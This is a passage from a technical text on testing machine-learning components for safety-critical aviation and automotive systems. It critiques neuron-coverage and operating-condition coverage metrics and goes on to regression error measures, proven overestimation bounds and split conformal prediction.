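DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced the simplest criterion. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t*, often zero, on at least one test:

**Neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)**

A set of criteria called DeepGauge followed in 2018. Most of them are based on each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data.

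- **Multisection coverage** divides this range into *k* equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach, over all neurons. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and *k* is 10, the outputs 0.4, 2.7, 2.9 and 7.1 reach three of its ten sections.
- **Boundary coverage** counts how often the tests push neurons outside the range, with one point available below it and one above. An output of 11.3 would cover the upper boundary of the neuron above. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper boundaries.
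- **Top-k coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In the version closest to the original, sign-sign coverage, two tests cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if:

1. the earlier neuron is active on one test and inactive on the other,
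2. every other neuron in its layer stays as it was, and
3. the later neuron also switches between active and inactive.

Three further versions replace one or both switches with a large change in value, because a neuron's output can change a great deal without reaching zero. The developer decides what counts as large. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double in one version and to grow at least fivefold in another.

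There are many more pairs than neurons. One of their networks has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 152 neurons but 2,860 pairs between adjacent layers. The calculation also requires comparing tests with each other. A thousand tests form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million.

### A network with two neurons

In a network with one input *x* and two hidden neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, 1 − *x*), the single test *x* = 0.5 gives 100% neuron coverage because both neurons output 0.5.

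Suppose the network subtracts both outputs from 1.5 and reports a sign if the result is positive, which happens whenever *x* lies between −0.5 and 1.5. If there is a sign only when *x* lies between 0 and 1, the network raises false alarms from −0.5 to 0 and from 1 to 1.5. The network answers correctly in the test at 0.5, so the test reveals neither of these regions. Neuron coverage would still be 100% if the network reversed all its answers, because the calculation uses neither the network's answer nor the correct one.

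The table shows how other criteria perform on this network, assuming that the training inputs ranged from −1 to 2 and each neuron's output therefore ranged from 0 to 2. For sign-sign coverage, the network's result counts as the neuron in the next layer.

| Criterion | Tests that achieve full coverage and find no error |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 0.5 |
| Top-1 coverage | 0.1 and 0.9 |
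| Strong neuron activation coverage | −1.5 and 2.5 |
| Multisection coverage, 2 sections | −0.8, 0.5 and 1.8 |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | None |
| Sign-sign coverage | −1, 0.5 and 2 |
| Every possible pattern of active and inactive neurons | −1, 0.5 and 2 |

Stricter criteria require more tests, but tests can satisfy most of these criteria and still miss both regions. Multisection coverage with ten sections is the exception, because reaching every section of the first neuron requires an input between 1.2 and 1.4, where the network is wrong.

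This success depends on the network having a single input, because covering the neuron's range then also covers the inputs. A neuron in an image network combines many pixels, and very different images can give it the same output. An image that the network gets wrong may therefore produce neuron outputs in sections that other images have already covered.

The criterion in the last row of the table is the neural-network equivalent of testing every path through a program. Meeting it takes three tests here, but larger networks have far too many patterns to test.

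### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data, rather than counting elements. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan et al., 2020) describes two versions, both of which use the outputs of one chosen layer.

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training responses with the same predicted class cluster around the test's response. The lower the density, the more surprising the test. The distance-based version finds the nearest training response of the same class, *a*, and then the response of another class that is nearest to *a*, called *b*:

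**surprise = distance from the test to *a* / distance from *a* to *b***

If *a* and *b* are 8 units apart, a test 2 units from *a* has a surprise of 0.25, and a test 6 units from *a* has a surprise of 0.75. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.

A single surprising image is informative because it suggests that the network is processing an input unlike its training data. This does not establish that a test set with high surprise coverage is better.

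### Coverage of ordinary test sets

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of 14 variants of coverage criteria on several networks. With a threshold of zero, the standard test images gave neuron coverage of 96% on LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits, and 100% on ResNet20, a larger network for small photographs. A tenth of the test images was enough to reach the maximum for LeNet-5.

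They then built six sets of 800 digit images each. One set contained images of only one digit, another contained all ten digits, and the rest fell in between. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero was 100% on every set and sign-sign coverage was 0%, so neither could distinguish a test of one digit from a test of all ten. Eleven of the 14 variants were highest on the set with all ten digits. Accuracy did not separate the sets, staying between about 96% and 97.5%.

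Sign-sign coverage was 0% because ordinary images seldom meet its conditions. This is partly due to Usman and colleagues applying it to groups of neurons to make it practical for large networks. Sun and colleagues used single neurons and built their tests specifically to cover pairs of them, reaching between 87% and 100% on ten digit-recognition networks.

One of the networks that Usman and colleagues tested, Tiny TaxiNet, is a regressor that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the runway centreline using images of 8 by 16 pixels. On its 7,386 test images, about a third of the neurons never became active, and sign-sign coverage was 28%. Usman and colleagues suggest that the test images, which came from a simulator, may not exercise the network enough, but the network may also have neurons it does not need. The percentage alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the developer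 would have to look at what is missing from the images.

### Coverage and errors

If coverage measures the quality of a test set, sets with higher coverage should reveal more errors. Early studies seemed to confirm this. When researchers expanded a test set with adversarial images, which are altered to make the network fail, coverage rose.

Chen and colleagues noticed that these studies had also made the test sets larger. They measured 58.5% multisection coverage for a ResNet-20 on 5,000 ordinary photographs. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

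They then kept the set size constant at 1,000 inputs and varied the share of adversarial ones. They tested nine combinations of network and data, including two driving regressors and a speech recogniser, with up to four kinds of attack each, which made 29 cases. For each case, they created 500 sets and calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. A correlation of 1 would mean that sets with more adversarial inputs always had higher coverage, and they regarded 0.4 as the lower limit of a moderate correlation.

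Multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in only one of the 29 cases and a negative one in 13. On one driving regressor, its correlation was −0.99 when the attack hid parts of the image, so a developer who chose the set with the highest coverage would have got the one with the fewest such images. Strong neuron activation coverage was the best of the five structural criteria, with at least moderate correlations in five cases.

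Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with moderate or stronger correlations on five of the nine combinations. But the results depend on settings for which there is no guidance, and a regulator could not rely on them because a developer could reverse them by changing a setting. When Chen and colleagues lowered the upper limit of the surprise range to exclude the most surprising tenth of the values, one correlation on handwritten digits fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and one on photographs from 0.71 to −0.86.

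On sets with only ordinary inputs, none of the seven criteria reached even a moderate correlation with the share of errors. This is weaker evidence against the criteria than it seems, because all the sets were random samples from the same data. Their error rates were therefore nearly equal, which left little variation for coverage to predict. However, the study still found no useful relation on ordinary inputs, which matter most for the sign detector.

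Usman and colleagues also tested a different kind of defect, in which an attacker adds a hidden trigger, such as a white square in the corner, to some training images and gives those images a wrong label. The network then works normally unless the trigger appears. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6% as they replaced up to 10% of a clean test set with triggered images. Coverage rose for only five of the 14 variants, none of which was a version of neuron coverage or of the MC/DC analogue.

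### Results on language models

The most recent large study concerns language models, which have far more neurons. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. They made small changes, such as typing errors, to produce one set of copies that the model still classified correctly and another that it misclassified. In their example, a model still classifies a question correctly when "How" becomes "Htow", but not when "medicine" becomes "medicwne".

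This design separates the effect of an error from the effect of adding more text. On models of the type used in chatbots, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and error-causing changes by 22.1. Averaged over all criteria and types of model, the error-causing texts added only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage responds to errors, but far too weakly to indicate whether a test set contains any.

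The criteria were better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons, they correctly ranked a set of different texts above sets of near-copies, and in 30 of 33 they ranked a set with two classes above sets with one. This agrees with what Usman and colleagues found for digits. The main results come from BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which are old models by 2026 and not candidates for critical embedded systems. The results are still useful because they show the same pattern as those for image networks.

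The developer of a sign detector can usually measure the variety of its test images by counting how many show rain, night or low sun, which is easier to check than a neuron-based measure. Neuron-based measures could help when the images are unlabelled or the labels omit something that affects the network.

### The analogy with software

The case for structural coverage as safety evidence for networks relies on an analogy with conventional software, where the reasoning is roughly as follows:

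1. Every element of the program is there to meet a requirement.
2. A fault lies in particular elements, and it can cause an error only when the program executes them.
3. An element that has passed a test will probably also work on similar inputs.
4. If the tests leave an element unexercised, engineers can find out why and correct the tests, the requirements or the code.

These premises sometimes fail for software too, as the third does for the program with "at least five" instead of "at least six". They hold often enough to make coverage useful for software, but each is much weaker for networks.

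Exercising a neuron does not exercise any particular requirement, because the neuron may contribute to many unrelated outputs. Sun and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by allowing groups of neurons, which they call features, in place of single neurons. But a group is meaningful to a safety engineer only if someone has shown what it responds to, and the coverage calculation does not show that.

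The premise about faults fails most clearly. In the two-neuron network, the false alarm at *x* = 1.2 comes from a neuron that the test at 0.5 already exercised. Usman and colleagues observe that almost every test of a real network exercises almost every neuron, and that the network's behaviour changes because the neurons' values change.

Adversarial attacks also undermine the premise about similar inputs. Finer criteria divide each neuron's range into smaller parts, but Chen and colleagues explain their results by the spread of adversarial inputs through the same regions as ordinary ones. Inputs that cause errors can therefore fall in a part that an ordinary image has already covered.

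Engineers can read a line of code that no test executes and decide whether it should be there. An inactive neuron is harder to judge, because it may be superfluous or it may respond to a rare condition missing from the tests. Usman and colleagues found a neuron in one network that no test had activated, and they mention both explanations but could not determine which was correct.

Sun and colleagues show that their criteria are stronger than neuron coverage, meaning that a test set with full sign-sign coverage must also activate every neuron. This result is correct, but it only ranks the criteria by how demanding they are. The ranking would matter for safety if tests that meet more demanding criteria found more of the errors that occur in operation, which is an empirical question.

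### Replies from defenders

Some researchers defend coverage as a guide for generating tests. A program alters existing inputs at random and keeps those that raise coverage as starting points for further changes. Ren and colleagues compared this method with unguided changes, using 10,000 generated texts each time. Without guidance, 1,589 texts caused errors. The number rose only to 1,604 with neuron coverage, to 1,815 with boundary coverage, and to 2,045 with three criteria together. The combination found 29% more errors than unguided changes and took about four and a half minutes more computing time.

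That is a modest but real benefit. Sun and colleagues also found many adversarial examples with their generated tests, including 6% to 19% of the test pairs for sign-sign coverage. Their search looked for two inputs as close together as possible, which favoured adversarial examples, so these figures do not show how much coverage itself contributed. In both studies, the useful product is the list of errors, which a developer can investigate and correct without claiming anything about the coverage percentage.

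Another reply is that simple criteria fail because they ignore how the network reaches its decision. Some newer criteria follow paths of neurons through several layers, or use relevance propagation to find which neurons contributed most to an answer. This addresses the objection that a neuron has no purpose of its own, since a path that led to the answer "sign" is at least connected to a function of the component. But these criteria require a lot of computation. Ren and colleagues calculate that for one path-based criterion, the computation grows exponentially with path length. They left that criterion out of their experiments, along with those that use relevance propagation.

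A related criterion, causality-aware coverage, measures the share of connections between neurons whose effect the test set makes statistically detectable. In tests, it rose more for error-causing texts than for harmless ones on all three types of model. On chatbot-type models, it rose by 0.6 percentage points for error-causing texts and 0.1 for harmless ones, a larger relative difference than for boundary coverage. The idea seems promising, but total coverage was only a few per cent, and nobody could yet say what percentage would be enough for a safety-related task.

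The most convincing defence of coverage is that it helps with debugging. The tool from Usman and colleagues counts how many tests cover each neuron and displays rarely used neurons in pale colours. In one experiment, a version of the MC/DC analogue gave 100% coverage both for a clean test set and for one with adversarial images, although the average number of test pairs covering each pair of neurons was about 35,000 for the first set and 44,000 for the second. Developers can use such counts to find neurons worth investigating and then look for images that activate them.

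Developers could also remove neurons that no test activates, which would save memory on an embedded computer. This is reasonable only if the tests represent the whole ODD, since the deleted neurons might be needed at dusk or in snow. The developers would also have to repeat the verification on the smaller network.

Usman and colleagues also suggest reducing a test set if a smaller one achieves the same coverage. This saves time in debugging but would be a serious mistake when the tests serve as safety evidence. Suppose a component passes 10,000 independent tests and the first 1,000 give the maximum neuron coverage. By the rule of three, the full set supports a failure rate of at most about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, while the reduced set only supports a limit of about 3 in 1,000.

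## Coverage of operating conditions

Testers can count operating conditions instead of neurons. To calculate this domain coverage, developers must first turn a description such as "taxiing by day or night at up to 30 knots" into a finite list of conditions.

### From a description to a table

Describing the operating conditions begins with choosing parameters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these into environmental parameters such as rain, operational parameters such as speed, and system health parameters such as a failed sensor. For the sign detector, the sun's height would be an environmental parameter, the aircraft's taxi speed an operational parameter, and dirt on the lens a health parameter.

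Each parameter needs a range, and some ranges depend on other parameters. The sun's maximum elevation, for example, depends on the latitude and date. EASA wants subject-matter experts to review the ranges and these dependencies.

The developers then divide each range into intervals. With five intervals for the distance to the sign, three for the speed and seven for the sun's height, for example, there are 5 × 3 × 7 = 105 combinations, or cells, and the testers count the images in each. EASA suggests such a count as one way to check that a dataset is complete. The result depends heavily on the width of the intervals. If the developers halve every interval, there are 840 cells. A set of 500 images could reach all 105 of the larger cells but at most 60% of the smaller ones, so a coverage percentage means little unless the reader knows which intervals were used.

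Real datasets leave many combinations of operating conditions empty. *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021), from the Japanese national research institute AIST, describes a trial count on about 2,000 photographs taken from cars. The trial used seven attributes, including weather, road type and traffic signal, with three to six values each, which gives 54,000 possible combinations, or 27 for every photograph.

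AIST therefore also looked at pairs of attributes. One pair, lighting and traffic signal, has 18 combinations. The set contained 626 photographs with normal lighting and no signal, but only four with bright light and a red signal, and none with bright light and a yellow one. Only four of the 18 combinations reached the threshold of 100 images that AIST set for its coverage analysis.

### Completeness and representativeness

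A dataset is complete if it contains enough examples of every relevant condition. It is representative if those conditions appear in the same proportions as in operation. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* calls these properties coverage and uniformity and warns that they can conflict.

In Tokyo, for example, it snows on one or two days a year. The developers of a self-driving car may need a far higher proportion of snow images than that, because the car has to recognise traffic lights in snow too. A shop that forecasts its sales may do better with the natural proportion, since extra weight on snowy days could make its forecasts worse for the rest of the year.

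AIST mainly discusses training data here, but test data have the same problem. Suppose the sign detector operates where snow falls on 0.4% of days. A representative test set of 10,000 images then contains about 40 with snow. If the detector misses the sign in four of them, its measured miss rate in snow is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 24%. The range would be wider if the images were not independent, for example if all 40 came from one snowy day.

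A test set with 2,500 snow images from several winters would give the miss rate in snow to within about one percentage point. But if a quarter of the images show snow, the set's overall miss rate does not apply to operation. Testers can correct it by weighting the miss rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in operation, but they need another source for those frequencies.

Using two test sets is therefore usually simpler. Developers can use a representative set to estimate the overall failure rate and a complete set to find where the model fails. Schweighofer and colleagues require a representative set when they ask for independent samples from a statistically defined domain. EASA expects developers to address both representativeness and completeness in each of the training, validation and test sets, which is hard when a dangerous condition is rare.

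Representativeness is also harder to check for images than for simple measurements. EASA suggests standard statistical tests to compare, for example, the distribution of altitudes in the data with that in operation. It accepts that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all the possible backgrounds.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose the sign detector's developers list five conditions (light, weather, distance, dirt on the lens and the state of the sign) with four values each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing all of them on a real taxiway would mean waiting a long time for the right weather, so the testers might settle for covering every pair of values from different conditions.

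The five conditions form 10 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each test covers 10 of them, so 16 tests are enough if no combination occurs twice. To find such a set, the tester draws a grid with the four kinds of light down the side and the four kinds of weather across the top, where each square is one test. The tester then fills in the other three conditions so that each value appears once in every row and column, and any two values of different conditions appear together in exactly one square.

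There are 10 ways to choose three conditions, and each has 64 combinations, which makes 640 triples. Each test covers 10 triples, so the 16 tests cover only 160 of them.

| What the tests must cover | Number of combinations | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 160 | 16 |
| Every triple | 640 | 64 |
| Every group of four | 1,280 | 256 |
| All five together | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Suppose the detector fails only when night, rain and a dirty lens occur together. The 16 tests include every pair of these conditions, but the chance that any test combines all three is only one in four. If none does, the detector passes every test even though pair coverage is 100%. If 20% of taxi operations take place at night, 10% in rain and 5% with a dirty lens, and these conditions are independent, all three coincide in 10 of every 10,000 operations. The component may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, so this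 combination alone leads to five times the permitted number of misses.

Sixty-four tests would cover every triple, but one test per triple is enough to reveal a fault only if the detector always fails on the triple that causes it. If the detector misses one sign in five in the dangerous situation, testers need 14 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing a miss. Repeating all 64 tests 14 times means running 896 tests. Five labels leave most of an image undetermined, so a single pass is weak evidence that the detector will work on other images with the same labels.

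Representative testing can find the same failure even if nobody has listed the conditions. The 15,000 encounters needed to support the limit of 2 in 10,000 would include about 15 with night, rain and a dirty lens all at once. Even if the detector missed only one sign in five in those conditions, the testers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

### Situation coverage

Shahbeigi and colleagues use their tables of conditions to write requirements, not to generate tests. They start from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade car cameras and end up with 22, in five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Each factor has two or three states. They combine the states within each group and remove contradictory combinations, which leaves tables of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows.

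Each row becomes the condition in a requirement. The first row of the table for use describes a camera with no degradation, and the last describes one that is out of position, contaminated, heavily obstructed and badly scratched. The requirement to detect pedestrians near a crossing applies separately to each row the system has to handle. If the detector fails on one row, the developers know which requirement it failed and can improve the model, protect the lens or restrict the ODD.

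The five tables have a manageable total of 252 rows only because Shahbeigi and colleagues never combine factors from different groups. Including every combination would give about 80.6 million rows. Lens scratches belong to the use group and low light to the environment group, so no row contains both, even though scratches can scatter the light of headlamps at night. A few dozen rows are enough to cover every pair of states among 22 such factors, including pairs from different groups.

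They also removed 36 of the 144 possible combinations in the table for use without stating the rule for excluding them. A reviewer would need that rule to check that none of the 36 can happen.

Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed the experts' input for this example and tested no model, so the example provides no evidence that tests based on such tables would find more failures than the same number of random tests. Kaakai and colleagues did not measure failures either. The main argument for counting conditions is that a missing condition is an obvious gap. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many dangerous failures such a table would reveal.

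### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to domain coverage is that it depends on the parameters someone thought to list. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), for example, the operational design domain (ODD) comes from scenarios written by experts, which are "deemed to cover" all the conditions in which the system must operate. Checking data against these scenarios does not show whether the scenarios are complete.

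ISO 21448 (2022), a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any equipment fault, divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Developers should make both hazardous areas acceptably small. A coverage table contains only known scenarios, so full coverage does not show how large the unknown hazardous area is.

Suppose an airport fits its signs with LED lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice, and the camera sometimes captures a sign while its lamps are off. If the developers never listed lamp type as a parameter, their coverage stays the same despite the new lamps.

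Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a network used during take-off that receives altitude and Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. Its designers left out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so at the same speed an aircraft has a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the network may respond as if the aircraft were flying more slowly, even though both inputs are within their permitted ranges. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty" and consider them especially hard to detect in operation.

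A wrong range is easier to notice. In the same example, the specification limits take-off speed to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed it. An input of Mach 0.45 is outside the range, so the developers can check whether they forgot cargo aircraft or excluded them on purpose.

People can also be wrong about what is impossible. AIST rightly distinguishes between conditions that never occur, such as snow in a Tokyo summer, and rare ones that a system may have to handle, such as snow there in spring. In the driving trial, it listed eight pairs of conditions that should not occur together, including rain with a dry road and a pedestrian on a motorway. Six of the eight appeared in the data. AIST suggests labelling errors as a cause and says developers can exclude such images from the dataset. Some probably were errors, but people do walk on motorways after a breakdown, and a detector's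 developers should look for more images of them.

### Ways of finding what is missing

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also consider expert-written ODDs to be often incomplete. They work at the German Aerospace Center and propose deriving the ODD from recorded data. Their method places a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition, with a value of 1 at that point that falls towards 0 further away. It then combines these values into one:

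**affinity(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))**, multiplied over all recorded conditions *i*.

Here αᵢ(*x*) is the value at *x* of the function around condition *i*. If the functions around two recorded conditions each equal 0.5 at *x* and the rest equal 0, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, which the method sets using other recorded data and a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding valid conditions. If the data include conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks nearby functions until it excludes those conditions.

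Deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data can capture relations between parameters that an expert would struggle to write down, but someone still has to choose which parameters to record. The method counts how often each condition occurred as evidence of coverage. These counts do not affect the ODD's shape, so a condition recorded once can extend the ODD as far as one recorded a thousand times. The method also risks circularity, because if developers derive the ODD from a dataset and then measure how well that dataset covers it, the measured coverage will be high even if the aircraft has never flown in snow.

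Field data are more useful when they record failures as well as conditions. The sign detector's developers could compare the aircraft's position with an airport map to find every sign that the aircraft passed but the detector did not confirm. This would reveal the flickering lamps even if nobody had thought of them, but only after the detector had missed some signs. Such misses are tolerable while a pilot is also looking out, but not when a single one could be catastrophic.

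A failure-free test on representative field data also puts an upper bound on the total risk from listed and unlisted conditions, because the testers count every miss, whatever its cause. This seems the best reply to the objection, but it works only for failure rates high enough to test and only while operating conditions stay the same. If an unlisted condition becomes more common, the developers may not notice that the result no longer applies.

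**Search in simulation** can find dangerous combinations without trying all of them. A search program changes the simulator's settings step by step towards those where the detector is least certain or misses the most images. It could quickly find the combination of night, rain and a dirty lens, but it could find the flickering lamps only if the simulator's designers had included flicker.

**Estimates of how often new situations occur** use a standard formula, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

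**P(next situation is of a new kind) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (situations observed)**

Suppose the developers sort 10,000 taxi operations into kinds of situation and find 12 kinds that occurred only once. About 12 in every 10,000 future operations will be of a kind they have not seen. To meet the limit of 2 failures in 10,000 operations, the component could fail in at most one in six of these new situations, even if it never failed in familiar ones. The estimate helps the developers decide whether to keep collecting data, but it depends on how they define a kind. If they sort only by light and weather, a flickering sign on a clear night counts as familiar once they have recorded any clear night.

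A runtime monitor can reject inputs that look different from the training data, but in the take-off example the inputs look normal. Kaakai and colleagues suggest also checking whether the network's output is within a permitted range. This check can catch some effects of a missing parameter, but not a wrong output within that range.

### Simulated and altered data

Developers often fill gaps in their data with altered copies of real images or with simulated ones. EASA allows both where data are incomplete or unrepresentative, but says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, which can be tested entirely on data generated by that model because the developers are testing whether the network reproduces it. They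 still need other evidence that the original model is right.

Altered copies of existing images add less coverage than the same number of new images. If developers make ten versions of each of 40 snow images by cropping them and changing the brightness, they have 400 images of only 40 scenes, perhaps all from one snowfall. Some changes also produce things that do not exist, such as a no-entry sign whose bar is vertical because the image was rotated by 90 degrees.

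AIST proposes a different way to get more images of rare conditions, such as water on the windscreen. The method adds the video frames from one second before and after each original image. These extra frames are real and may help in training, but with three images per clip, 34 clips would be enough to pass the threshold of 100 images. For test data, the threshold should apply to separate encounters with the condition.

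Simulation can produce new scenes and conditions that are too dangerous or rare to test in the field. Testers have to measure whether its results hold in the field for each simulator and each kind of condition, because a simulator may reproduce darkness well and wet glass badly. Suppose they repeat 200 simulated encounters on a real taxiway, 40 that the detector failed in simulation and 160 that it passed. The detector now fails 24 of the 40 and 8 of the 160. So 60% of the simulated failures also occur on the taxiway, and 5% of the simulated passes turn out to be failures.

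Situations that the detector passes in simulation but fails in reality can account for more of the real failures than situations it fails in both. If the detector passes 99% of the situations in operation when they are simulated, then at these rates about 89% of the real failures happen in those situations. Testers who repeat only the simulated failures on the taxiway would miss them, so they should also repeat a random sample of the passes.

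## Numerical error, stated uncertainty and abstention

In any operating condition, testers can count a classifier's right and wrong answers. A regressor is nearly always slightly wrong, so they have to measure how wrong it is and in which direction. Most publications report one of two averages. If *eᵢ* is the estimate minus the true value in case *i*, and there are *n* cases:

- **Mean absolute error (MAE)** = (1/*n*) Σ |*eᵢ*|
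- **Root-mean-square error (RMSE)** = √((1/*n*) Σ *eᵢ*²), which gives large errors more weight

Suppose two regressors each make 10,000 distance estimates. Regressor A is wrong by 1 metre in 9,995 cases and by 100 metres in the other five. Regressor B is wrong by 3 metres every time.

| | Regressor A | Regressor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.05 m | 3 m |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.4 m | 3 m |
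| Largest error | 100 m | 3 m |
| Errors above 10 m | 5 in 10,000 | None |

A is better on both averages, but the taxiing aircraft has 19 metres to spare on a dry surface, which is enough to absorb any of B's errors but not any of A's five large ones. If each estimate belongs to a separate taxi operation and the large errors are in the dangerous direction, A fails in 5 of every 10,000 operations, which exceeds the sign detector's limit of 2.

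A safety requirement should therefore state a tolerance and limit how often errors may exceed it. Some developers report a high percentile of the errors instead, but the percentile has to match the safety objective. A's 99.9th percentile is still only 1 metre, because just 0.05% of its errors are large.

### Errors in the dangerous direction

Overestimates of remaining useful life are dangerous because the operator keeps using a part that is about to fail. Researchers often use a NASA score that penalises them more heavily than underestimates. Overestimating the remaining life by *e* cycles adds exp(*e*/10) − 1 points, while underestimating it by *e* cycles adds exp(*e*/13) − 1. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) gives the penalty for a 20-cycle error as 6.39 points for an overestimate and 3.66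 for an underestimate.

The score is still a single total, so it can hide the errors it is meant to penalise. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports a total of 320 points on one set of test engines and concludes that its model minimises dangerous overestimates. That total could come from 100 engines whose lives the model underestimates by about 19 cycles each, or from one engine overestimated by about 58 cycles and perfect estimates for all the others. The number and size of the overestimates would be much better evidence.

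For braking distance, underestimates are the dangerous errors. Airbus's physical model of braking distance needs too much computing power to run on an aircraft, so Airbus researchers trained a small neural network to imitate it. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports that the network was accurate, with a mean squared error of 5.3, but underestimated the distance in 55% of test cases. Penalising underestimates more heavily in training only reduced this share to 53%.

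The researchers then ran the network on 181,000 further cases, found its largest underestimate and added that amount to every output. Underestimates fell to at most 1 in 100,000 on the test set. The mean squared error rose to between 94 and 142, depending on the training method, making the RMSE four to five times larger than before. The error of 94 came from a training method that takes this addition into account. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) introduced that method.

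They also derived a formal limit of 4 underestimates per 10,000 inputs for the shifted network, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the 181,000 test cases were misleading. Like any measured failure rate, this limit holds only for inputs drawn with the same frequencies as the test cases, as Ducoffe acknowledges.

### Proven bounds on the output

A proof can remove this dependence on frequencies. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) gives a method for reference models whose output never falls when an input rises. Braking distance, for example, never falls when speed rises.

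1. The developers divide the range of inputs into boxes. In each box, the reference model's value at the upper corner is at least as high as anywhere else in the box.
2. They train a network without negative weights, which ensures that its output never falls when an input rises either.
3. They check that the network's output at the *lower* corner of each box is at least the reference value at the *upper* corner.

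The network's output anywhere in a box is at least its output at the lower corner, so it is never below the reference value.

Suppose speed is the only input, the deceleration is 6 metres per second squared, and one box runs from 10 to 11 metres per second. The reference braking distance is 8.3 metres at the lower end and 10.1 at the upper end, so the network must output at least 10.1 metres at 10 metres per second, overestimating the distance by at least 1.8 metres. A box a tenth as wide reduces this to about 0.2 metres. With six inputs, however, making the boxes a tenth as wide in each direction requires a million times as many.

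Gauffriau and his co-authors applied the method to a six-input simulation of a physical process in an aircraft. An ordinary network had an RMSE of 3.3 but underestimated the true value in about 35% of test cases. The networks with a proof had RMSEs of 309 and 446. In operation, the aircraft compares the estimate with a threshold before taking a certain action. The overestimates make it take the action less often, but only when this is safe, and the researchers considered the result acceptable.

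They also trained an ordinary network on values raised by 300. It had an RMSE of 303 and no underestimates in the test, so nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from the large margin. A smaller margin might also have avoided underestimates in the test, but only the proof covers untested inputs.

The developers still need separate evidence that the reference model is correct, and a regressor that estimates distance from camera images has no reference model.

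Developers without a reference model can instead assume a limit on how fast the true value changes with the input. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) defines the worst-case error as the largest error possible under any function that fits the data and respects this limit. Suppose braking distance changes by at most 5.1 metres for each metre per second of speed, and the nearest measurement was taken at a speed 2 metres per second away. The true distance is then within 10.2 metres of the measured one. The bound grows as the input moves away from the data, as it should, but it fails if the surface suddenly changes from dry to icy.

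### Split conformal prediction

Instead of proving one bound for all inputs, developers can have the component output an interval with each estimate. Split conformal prediction produces such intervals for any model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. With 999 calibration cases and an allowance of 1% for intervals that miss the true value, it works as follows:

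1. The developers train the model and set aside 999 cases that it has not seen.
2. They run the model on these cases and record the size of each error.
3. They sort the errors and take number (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990, counting from the smallest.
4. In operation, the component adds this error to each estimate and subtracts it to get the ends of the interval.

If the 990th smallest of the 999 calibration errors is 4 metres, an estimate of 20 metres becomes "16 to 24 metres". The method works when the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order of size. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error. This holds for any model, so a poor model also gets 99% coverage, but with wider intervals.

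The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Independent draws from the same operating conditions meet this requirement, but successive video images do not. Calibration data collected in summer also fail to meet it if the aircraft flies in winter.

To get an upper limit on braking distance, the developers can record how much too low each estimate was and add the 990th smallest of these amounts to every output. The Airbus shift adds the largest amount instead.

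### How many calibration cases are needed

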